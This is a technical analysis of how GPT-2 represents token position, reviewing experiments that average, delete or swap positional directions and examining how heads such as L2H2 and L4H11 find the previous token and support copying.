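Most of Yedidia's evidence consists of single prompts and attention plots. Yedidia reports no average loss over many texts, so "hardly changed" is not quantified, and a small but general decline in performance could have gone unnoticed.

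### How much the averaging removes

A second made-up helix shows how gentle the edit is. Let it have radius 1 and make two full turns over 1,024 positions, so that each step turns it by about 0.7 degrees. Averaging a group of ten moves the outermost embeddings in the group by 4.5 positions, or 3.2 degrees. Ignoring the advance along the axis, the effect for each group size is:

| Group size | Largest move | Angle | Variance of the circle removed | GPT-2's real output |
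|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 positions | 1.4° | 0.03% | Nearly unchanged |
| 10 | 4.5 positions | 3.2° | 0.1% | Nearly unchanged |
| 20 | 9.5 positions | 6.7° | 0.5% | Nearly unchanged |
| 50 | 24.5 positions | 17° | 3% | Begins to break down around here |
| 100 | 49.5 positions | 35° | 12% | Begins to break down around here |

Averaging the embeddings in groups of ten removes fine position (whether a token is at 503 or 504) but keeps coarse position (whether it is near 100 or near 500). A head that distinguishes the start of a text from the middle would therefore receive almost the same signal. The unchanged output suggests only that GPT-2 can do without the fine differences in the table, not that it ignores the helix. GPT-2's real matrix also has variance outside the helix, and averaging would remove more of any faster waves there than of the helix.

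Position 0 is a special case because its embedding lies far from the curve. Averaging it with the next nine leaves all ten positions with a tenth of its offset. Ran-Milo and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-2's attention sink by replacing that one embedding, so averaging would probably weaken the sink too. Yedidia doesn't report how much attention position 0 received after the edit. The sink may have survived, or the model may not have needed it for the test prompts.

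### Another source of fine position

Heads in layer 0 receive only token vectors and position embeddings as input, so averaging should impair those that need fine-grained position information. Yedidia looked quickly at plots for all 144 heads and reported that averaging made little difference to most of them but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7.

Those two exceptions make sense given how layer 0's heads spread their attention. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* isolates the positional part of each head's scores and applies the softmax to that part alone. In layer 0, this gives the attention pattern the head would have if every token were identical. L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 concentrate on the last few tokens, seven other heads decline slowly with distance, and L0H5 and L0H11 attend almost evenly to everything. Groups of ten would blur a pattern a few tokens wide but barely alter a broad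 one. (Yedidia did not list L0H3, which should have suffered as well.)

Sharply local attention patterns are also common in layers 2 and 3, which contain L2H2 and L3H3. Since these heads kept working after the averaging, they must get fine-grained positional information from something layers 0 and 1 wrote to the residual stream. Yedidia attributes this information to the early heads that attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, whose output changes at each position because of the causal mask.

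The running average of the position embeddings shows how this could restore what the edit removed. Write p̃ᵢ for the embedding at position i after averaging in groups, and aᵢ for the mean of p̃₀ to p̃ᵢ, which a head with perfectly even attention would pass on. Then

aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ = (p̃ᵢ − aᵢ₋₁)/(i + 1)

Inside a group, the averaged embeddings p̃ᵢ and p̃ᵢ₋₁ are equal, but the running averages aᵢ and aᵢ₋₁ still differ. On the two-turn helix, the running average changes by about 0.006 per step near position 100 and 0.002 near position 500, compared with 0.012 between neighbours in the original table. Later heads would have to amplify these smaller differences, and do so more strongly further into the text. Running GPT-2 on a repeated token with the averaged matrix would test this directly. The positional curve at layer 2 should advance at every token if Yedidia is right, and jump every ten tokens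 if not.

The mask on its own probably couldn't supply fine position deep in a text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied models with rotary encoding. If a score depends only on distance, as f(i − j), the attention weight is

exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The sum Zᵢ gains one term at each position, so the weight depends slightly on absolute position even though the score does not. But if the distant terms are small, Zᵢ soon barely grows. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position helps predict a head's attention once distance is known. The effect was concentrated in the first five positions, fell to about a quarter over the next seven, halved again by positions 12 to 24, and was small after that. When they removed the mask, 9% to 35% of the overall effect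 remained. GPT-2's fine-grained position information more plausibly comes from the mask and the position matrix together, as in the running average.

In GPT-2, it is still unclear whether the position embeddings or the causal mask drives the early heads. Adler and colleagues trace the varying attention to position 0 in three of their positional heads (L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7) to the position embedding in the query. In L1H3 and L1H8, this attention falls over the course of the text. The mask could produce the same decline, because later tokens spread their attention over more positions. That alone can't explain L2H7, where attention to position 0 rises. A good linear fit from the position embeddings doesn't show that they are the cause either, since they can fit almost any smooth function of position. Averaging the embeddings in blocks of ten would also help here, because attention that depends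 only on the query's embedding would then change every ten tokens, while the mask's effect would change at every token.

Yedidia tested the role of earlier attention by leaving the position matrix intact and preventing every fifth token from attending to the token just before it in layers 0 to 3. This visibly disrupted L4H11's pattern, so L4H11 evidently depends on something that earlier layers carry forward from the preceding token. But those layers include the previous-token heads L2H2 and L3H3, and the edit blocked them along with the heads that attend evenly. The result therefore doesn't establish that the evenly attending heads supply the fine position.

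### How L2H2 finds the previous token

Yedidia worked out how L2H2 operates from its attention scores before the mask and softmax are applied. Near the current position, later tokens score higher than earlier ones, even among the future tokens that the mask will remove. The exception is the current token, which scores well below its neighbours.

The rise suggests that the query isn't aimed at the position L2H2 has to find. Suppose a query on the two-turn helix points from the axis towards position t. Leaving out the advance, it gives position j a score of

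cos ω(j − t)

where ω is the angle of one step, about 0.0123 radians. Position t wins, but the positions on either side score only 0.000075 less. If the query instead points along the curve's tangent at t, in the direction of increasing position, the score is

sin ω(j − t)

and each position near t scores about 0.0123 more than the one before. The tangent separates neighbours 163 times better. This matters because token vectors and other material leak into the positional directions. A leak that changed scores by 0.001 would overwhelm a lead of 0.000075 but would leave the order along the tangent intact.

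A quarter of a turn is 128 positions, so sin ω(j − t) equals cos ω(j − t − 128). Following the tangent is therefore the same as aiming at a position 128 places ahead, and a head can do it with the kind of fixed rotation that would let it attend a set distance back. In BERT, which has no causal mask, such a head would attend far ahead. In GPT-2, the mask removes the future tokens, so the current token has the highest score. L2H2 then lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, and the previous token ends up with the highest score.

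Suppose the head multiplies its scores by 326, so that each token scores 4 points more than the one before it, and subtracts 8 points from any token that matches the current one. The current token matches itself, so it ends up 4 points below the previous token, which receives 96% of the attention. If the previous token is the same word, it also loses 8 points, and the attention divides almost evenly between the current token and the one two places back. Yedidia found that repeated tokens do disturb the pattern, and L4H11's attention plot has a visible flaw where a word occurs twice in a row.

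In longer texts, the tangent also gives the highest possible score to a position 384 places back, because three quarters of a turn behind the current position is the same point on the circle as a quarter of a turn ahead. The head would attend there unless it also favoured later positions along the axis of the helix, by at least 0.0027 per position in this example. Heads in layer 0 do favour later positions. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calculates the parts of layer 0's attention scores directly from GPT-2's weights. The part that comes from the query bias and the key's position embedding rises steadily with position, so after masking it favours the most recent tokens. The position-position part is wavy but also favours nearby tokens. When the two are added and put through the softmax, the waves almost disappear.

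Kamoda and colleagues then compared this prediction with attention from position 500 on web text. It matched L0H7 well but not L0H1, because L0H1 attends strongly to tokens identical to the current one, whereas L2H2 attends less to identical tokens than to others.

Their analysis independently supports a rising score cut off by the mask, but not the tangent itself. A query bias is the same at every position, so it gives one fixed direction, whereas the tangent turns as the query moves along the curve. Examining L2H2's scores without the mask could distinguish the two. With a tangent on the two-turn helix, the scores would stop rising about 128 positions ahead of the query, while with a fixed direction along the axis they would keep rising.

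If L2H2 works as Yedidia describes, a head could single out the previous token even if the position embeddings lay on a straight line, by penalising tokens that match the current one. This also weakens the argument that training bends the curve to make looking one token back possible. The curl would then need another explanation, perhaps that it keeps the embeddings short.

### L4H11 and copying

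In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the average attention to the previous token is higher than to the token at any other distance. Yedidia ranked these heads by the ratio of their second-highest average to their highest. The ratio is 0.33 for L2H2 and L3H3, 0.18 for L5H6, and 0.01 for L4H11.

L4H11's raw scores also have a different shape, with no dip at the current token and a separate peak at the previous one. A head can raise or lower the score of matching tokens directly, but a peak at the previous token requires information about which token that is. Yedidia concludes that L4H11 combines the outputs of earlier, less precise heads. Six heads in layers 1 to 3 (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) show the dip at the current token seen in L2H2.

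A second averaging test supports this division of labour. Yedidia averaged the extended positional embeddings, the position-dependent part of the residual stream at a later layer, in groups of ten. Averaging them just before L2H2 ruined that head's attention pattern, but averaging them just before L4H11 made little difference. Averaging in tens is therefore harmless in the position matrix but not at layer 2, as expected if layers 0 and 1 restore fine position and L2H2 depends on it.

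The result for L4H11 is less informative about what that head does use. Yedidia measured the extended embeddings on a prompt of one repeated token, where every token matches the current one. The penalty then applies to all of them equally and has no effect after the softmax, so heads like L2H2 would mostly attend to the current token. The measured vectors would therefore lack anything these heads normally write about the previous token, so averaging the vectors would not remove that information. L4H11 could be matching the content that earlier heads copied from the previous token, but it would also need position to pick the right occurrence of a word that appears several times nearby.

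*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes how previous-token heads work with induction heads, which continue a sequence the model has seen before. If B follows A, a previous-token head writes information about A into the residual stream at B. When A appears again, an induction head can find B and predict it. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* tested 800 prompts in which GPT-2 has to form an acronym from three words. It replaced the outputs of individual heads with those from prompts with different earlier words, and found that L4H11, L1H0 and L2H2 were among the heads that carry information forward from one word to the next. Many heads each contributed a small share of the effect.

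Yedidia tested L4H11's role in copying by rerouting its attention. The prompt again asked GPT-2 to repeat a string, this time "ninja turtle pirate", and ended after the reply's first word, "ninja". GPT-2 normally gives "turtle" a probability of 99%. Yedidia changed L4H11's attention so that it marked "pirate" instead of "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

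General damage would be unlikely to raise the probability of exactly the word the account predicts. But the rerouting made little difference until Yedidia doubled L4H11's output, so under normal conditions the model does not depend on this head alone. Yedidia suspects that later layers also use the output of the earlier previous-token heads, which still marked "turtle" as the next word. That would fit the small effects of individual heads in the acronym task. Yedidia reports no control run with doubled output and normal attention, which would show how much of the change came from the doubling. The experiment also used only one prompt, so it does not show how often rerouting L4H11 would redirect copying in other texts.

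## Deleting or swapping positional directions inside GPT-2

Averaging neighbouring embeddings preserves the broad shape of GPT-2's curve. Wang made a harsher edit, deleting whole directions from the residual stream of GPT-2 small, medium and large, and measured how much of the models' ability to copy from context remained. Deleting the two directions with the most positional variance reduced copying far less than deleting two others, chosen partly for how strongly the attention heads use them.

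### Copying random tokens

Wang's prompts consist of a beginning-of-text token, 128 random tokens and an exact repeat of those 128 tokens. Nothing in the first copy is predictable, but a model can predict the second copy by looking up each token in the first. The induction gain measures how much the repetition helps:

G = L₁ − L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the first and second copies, over 32 prompts. GPT-2 small has losses of 12.56 and 0.25 nats, so its gain, G = L₁ − L₂, is 12.31 nats. An edit that leaves a gain of G′ has destroyed a share 1 − G′/G of the original gain.

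To delete a plane, Wang puts two perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the columns of a matrix V and replaces each vector x in the residual stream with

x − VVᵀx

This subtracts the component of x along each of the two directions. The deletion is repeated at the input of every layer and before the output, because a head or MLP could write into the plane after an earlier deletion. Within a layer, the attention block can still pass information to the MLP through the plane.

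The table compares the top two principal directions of the position matrix with a second plane, which Wang found using reader-writer PCA. Text loss is the loss on passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text.

| Model | Plane deleted | Loss on first copy | Loss on second copy | Gain destroyed | Rise in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 12.56 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Small | Top two of W_pos | 12.60 | 4.14 | 31.3% | 0.4 |
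| Small | Reader-writer | 12.84 | 11.89 | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| Medium | None | 12.57 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Medium | Top two of W_pos | 12.54 | 0.49 | 2.3% | 0.1 |
| Medium | Reader-writer | 13.69 | 11.54 | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| Large | None | 12.54 | 0.26 | – | – |
| Large | Top two of W_pos | 12.54 | 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| Large | Reader-writer | 12.48 | 10.25 | 81.8% | 1.3 |

Random planes destroyed 0.2%, 1.3% and 0.1% of the gain in the three models, taking the median of five planes for each.

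The failure in GPT-2 small is worse than 31.3% suggests, because the gain is measured in logarithms. The edit raises the loss from 0.25 to 4.14, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 78% to 1.6%. In the medium and large models, the same edit lowers this probability only from nearly 80% to about 61%.

The average loss doesn't show whether GPT-2 small copies every token a little worse or fails completely on about a third of them. Losses at individual positions could distinguish these cases and test the helix. If the deletion removed the axis of the helix and one of its two circular coordinates, the remaining coordinate would be a single wave, cos ωt. Neighbouring positions are hardest to tell apart near the wave's peaks and troughs, so the copying errors should cluster there.

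### Choosing a plane from the weights

Reader-writer PCA looks for directions that many parts of the model read from or write to. For a weight matrix X and a direction v of length 1, Wang computes

C²(X, v) = ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in X. The result is the share of the matrix's total squared size that lies along v. For the position matrix, it is the share of the embeddings' squared length in that direction.

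The method adds up this share over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the token embeddings, the position matrix and the output matrix. In GPT-2 small that makes 579 matrices, each with equal weight. An eigendecomposition, the same operation as in PCA, finds the directions with the largest totals, and Wang keeps the top ten. From these, the method selects the two with the highest ratio

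C²(W_pos, v) / C²(W_E, v)

where W_E is the table of token vectors. The aim is to find directions that carry a lot of position and little content.

The method's result can differ from the leading positional directions. Suppose, for example, that one direction holds 40% of the squared size of the position matrix, W_pos, and 4% of the token table's, while another holds 3% and 0.1%. The ratios are 10 and 30, so the method ranks the second direction higher, although its share of W_pos is less than a tenth as large. A leading direction of W_pos might not even reach the top ten, because W_pos is only one of the 579 matrices.

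In GPT-2 small, the two canonical angles between the reader-writer plane and the plane spanned by the top two directions of W_pos are about 66 and 86 degrees. In GPT-2 large, they are 81 and 84 degrees. The planes overlap slightly more than random planes would but are clearly different. Wang compares the reader-writer plane only with these top two directions, and nearly all of GPT-2's position matrix fits in about 30, so the reader-writer plane could still lie within the wider positional subspace.

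For GPT-2, the formula uses the position matrix without first subtracting the average embedding. A direction in which every position has the same large value would therefore count as strongly positional, even though it couldn't be used to tell any two positions apart.

### Variance and use

Three directions account for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position matrix, so the top two must account for about 60% or more. Yet deleting those two leaves most of the induction gain, while deleting the reader-writer plane removes nearly all of it. Variance in the position matrix is therefore a poor guide to which directions copying depends on.

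Size measured across all the weights is also a poor guide. In Pythia-160m, a small model with rotary encoding, Wang chose the two directions with the largest totals, without considering position, and deleted them. This destroyed 46% of the gain, while deleting the pair with the highest ratios destroyed 95.8%.

The reader-writer plane matters for more than copying. Deleting it multiplies perplexity on ordinary text by about 5 in the small model, 30 in the medium and 4 in the large. Some of that increase could come from the loss of copying, because real texts repeat names and phrases, but another of Wang's experiments suggests that this accounts for only a small part. In GPT-2 small, Wang replaced the outputs of 30 heads, including the five main induction heads, with their averages. This destroyed 94.7% of the gain but raised the text loss by only 0.51 nats, about a third of the rise caused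 by deleting the plane.

Part of the remaining damage may come from setting the plane's coordinates to zero. Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages because zeroing a head also removes a constant that later components depend on, which makes the head seem more important than it is. The same objection applies to deleting a plane and to zeroing the massive activations in Llama 2. Replacing the plane's coordinates with their averages would show how much of the 92.3% depends on information that varies between tokens.

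The loss on the first copy is not an adequate check for general damage. Deleting the reader-writer plane raises it by only 0.28 nats in GPT-2 small, but the tokens are random, so this loss barely measures the model's knowledge of language. A change in it can also hide what happens to copying, because the induction gain is the first-copy loss minus the second-copy loss. When Wang deleted the two largest coordinates of the residual stream in GPT-2 large, the gain rose by 19% because the loss on the first copy rose from 12.54 to 15.08, while the loss on the second copy rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.46.

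In GPT-2 small, the two largest coordinates are 447 and 138, which also help later heads find position 0. Deleting them removed 57.5% of the gain and raised the text loss by 4.2 nats. Some of the damage could therefore come from disrupting the attention sink, although Wang did not measure attention to position 0 after the edit.

### Position left after the deletion

A helix spans three dimensions, so deleting two directions leaves at least one. If the two circular directions are deleted, the embeddings still advance steadily along the axis, and a head that works as Yedidia describes for L2H2 could use that advance to find the previous token. The deletion also leaves the causal mask intact.

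The prompts use only positions 0 to 256, a quarter of the table, while the two principal directions were computed from the whole table. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so embeddings lie partly in other directions, so the deletion may have left much of the variation between the positions the prompts used. The passages of ordinary text were also 256 tokens long, so the principal directions may still matter in longer texts, even though GPT-2 large's loss on these passages was unchanged.

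A stronger test would run PCA on the embeddings of the positions in the prompt and delete 3, 10 and then 30 directions. Repeating the test with the prompt at later positions would show whether the result depends on the irregular first positions. Wang deleted more than two directions only in the rotary models, and chose them by the ratio of position to token content.

Copying is also only one ability, and it depends on position mainly through the previous-token heads. An ability that depends on coarse position, such as treating the start of a document differently from the middle, might suffer more when the leading directions are removed.

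### Heads that read the position matrix

Wang also uses the weights to estimate which heads read the position matrix. If R is the matrix through which a head reads the stream and W is the matrix that writes to it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖)

If the two matrices had random orientations, C² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small. A much higher value means that the head is most sensitive to directions in which the position embeddings are large, and a much lower value means that it is mostly insensitive to those directions.

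Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position matrix more strongly than chance. Almost all other heads, including those in layer 0, read it less strongly than chance. The result for layers 1 and 2 fits with other evidence, since those layers contain the previous-token head L2H2 and all five positional heads that Adler and colleagues found.

The result for layer 0 could be consistent with Yedidia's finding that L0H4 and L0H7 depend on fine differences between position embeddings, despite the apparent conflict, because coupling is an average over everything a head reads. If a head has one strongly positional direction and 63 others that have little overlap with the position matrix, its overall coupling could be below chance even though position controls its attention. Position embeddings also make up a large part of the residual stream at layer 0, which otherwise contains only token vectors, so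 a weakly coupled head could still respond strongly to position.

Coupling also leaves out the query biases, which help direct attention to recent tokens and to position 0. A later head may read position in a form that earlier components have changed, as the EPE swaps showed for the attention sink. A head with low coupling to the original matrix may therefore still use position.

### Swapping the order of two names

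Swapping positional information can reveal more than deleting it, because a swap should change the model's output predictably. The best-studied case in GPT-2 small is the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced how the model does this. At the second "John", one group of heads detects that the name has appeared before, and induction heads bring information about whether its first mention came before or after "Mary". Other heads then carry the repeated name and its position relative to "Mary" to the final token, where the heads that produce the answer use both signals to copy "Mary" instead of "John".

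Two changes to the prompt separate the signals. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves it to a different place, while "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" puts a different repeated name in the original place. The internal vectors from either version can then replace the corresponding vectors in the original run.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, replaced only part of the vector at a time. They first divided the residual stream into perpendicular subspaces without using any labels. Their method rotates the space so that each vector has a close neighbor within every subspace, because a subspace for one kind of information, such as the previous word, should contain tight clusters, while one that mixes unrelated kinds should be more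 scattered. The method starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and merges those that still share a lot of information.

They measured the effect of each replacement by how far it reduced the model's preference for the right name over the repeated one. Let D be the right name's score before the softmax minus the repeated name's. The effect is

D(original run) − D(edited run)

averaged over 1,000 prompts. At the final token after layer 8, with the order of the names reversed, one subspace of 32 dimensions had an effect of 2.31. The next two had effects of 0.78 and 0.30. An effect of 2.31 reduces the odds of the right name against the repeated one by a factor of about ten, although the model's answer changes only if its original preference was smaller than that.

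The effect was even more concentrated earlier in the model. After layer 4, Huang and Hahn edited the activations at the tokens that follow the two names in the first clause. A 64-dimensional subspace that mostly represents the previous token had an effect of 3.60, and no other subspace exceeded 0.03. Changing which name is recorded as preceding each token is evidently enough to change the later heads' output.

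Huang and Hahn summarised the distribution of effects with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when one subspace has nearly all the effect. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. For PCA, they divided the principal components into blocks of the same sizes, and the table gives the better of two orderings.

| Information replaced | Place in the model | Their subspaces | PCA |
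|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | After the two names, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Order of the repeated name | Its second mention, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Order of the repeated name | Final token, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Repeated name | Final token, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Grouping directions by variance was again worse at isolating the information the model uses. How much worse is less certain, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and chose the one that scored best on these tests and a similar test about years. The identity of the repeated name also remained spread over several subspaces, so the two signals were only partly separated.

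Replacing part of a vector with the same part from another run can also create a misleading effect. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 in the original run and −1 in the other run but doesn't affect the output, while the second coordinate does affect the output but is always 0. Replacing the component along the diagonal (1, 1) turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes because the second coordinate now has a value it never normally has. Deleting the component along the diagonal has the same problem, since it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5).

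Huang and Hahn argue that their method would avoid such a diagonal because it looks for subspaces that share little information. They also inspected which texts produce similar vectors in each subspace. This makes an artificial effect less likely, but it doesn't prove that every strong effect comes from a pathway the model normally uses. Wang chose the reader-writer plane from the weights without a similar test of independence, so artificial effects are a greater concern when that plane is deleted.

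### Overlap with the position matrix

The order of two names is a different kind of position from a token's place in the input. It has only two values, before and after, and it stays the same when an extra sentence at the start moves both names to later positions. The model could compute it by comparing position embeddings or by using the word after the repeated name's first mention, which is "and" if that name came first and "went" if it came second.

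Huang and Hahn found a 32-dimensional subspace after layer 4 in which tokens from similar positions in the input, such as those around 118 or 565, group together whatever the words are. This subspace is perpendicular to the one for the previous token. They found another 32-dimensional subspace for position after layer 9, so GPT-2 keeps this information well beyond the early layers.

The layer-4 edit had almost no effect in the subspace for position in the input, but the model may still use that subspace. Reversing the names leaves each edited token at the same position in the prompt, so the edit added almost no new information there. Replacing the subspace's contents with those from a token ten places earlier would test whether the model uses it.

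In the subspace with the strongest effect at the final token, nearly all vectors point the same way, and they are especially long at end-of-text tokens. Huang and Hahn suggest that this subspace may be part of a general signal to avoid attending to some part of the context. The long vectors resemble the massive activation at position 0, so any overlap between this subspace and the position matrix might involve position 0's unusual embedding more than the helix.

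These experiments don't establish whether the subspaces overlap the directions of W_pos. Huang and Hahn have released their rotation matrices, so anyone could calculate how much of the variance of W_pos lies in each subspace. A random 32-dimensional subspace would contain about 4%. A much larger share in the layer-4 position subspace would link it to the original curve. A share near 4% in the name-order subspace would suggest that the model stores order separately.

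### Similar deletions in rotary models

In models with rotary encoding, the residual stream still varies with position. Wang estimated this variation in three Pythia models by averaging the middle layer's input at each position over 32 sequences of random tokens. Deleting the top two directions of these averages reduced the induction gain by 32.1% in Pythia-160m, 87.9% in Pythia-2.8B and 68.1% in Pythia-6.9B. The reductions in the two larger models were far greater than those from the same kind of deletion in any GPT-2 model.

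Text loss also rose by 4.2 to 9.3 nats, so the edit did severe general damage. The averages include position 0, whose unusual vector could dominate the top directions, as it does the first principal component in GPT-2's middle layers. Repeating the measurement without position 0 would give a fairer comparison with GPT-2's helix.

Ruscio and colleagues tried to locate absolute position more narrowly in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Their edits included deleting the single direction that best predicts a token's position and disabling the heads that attend most to the attention sink. They conclude that the effect of absolute position on attention can't be traced to particular heads or a few directions. The causal mask would explain this, because its effect on the softmax doesn't depend on any direction in the residual stream.

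Editing the input had a clearer effect on the part of the signal that passes through the stream. Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from Llama-3.2-3B, then replaced the embedding of the beginning-of-text token with that of a random token. The replacement removed 40% of the remaining dependence on absolute position at the first five positions.
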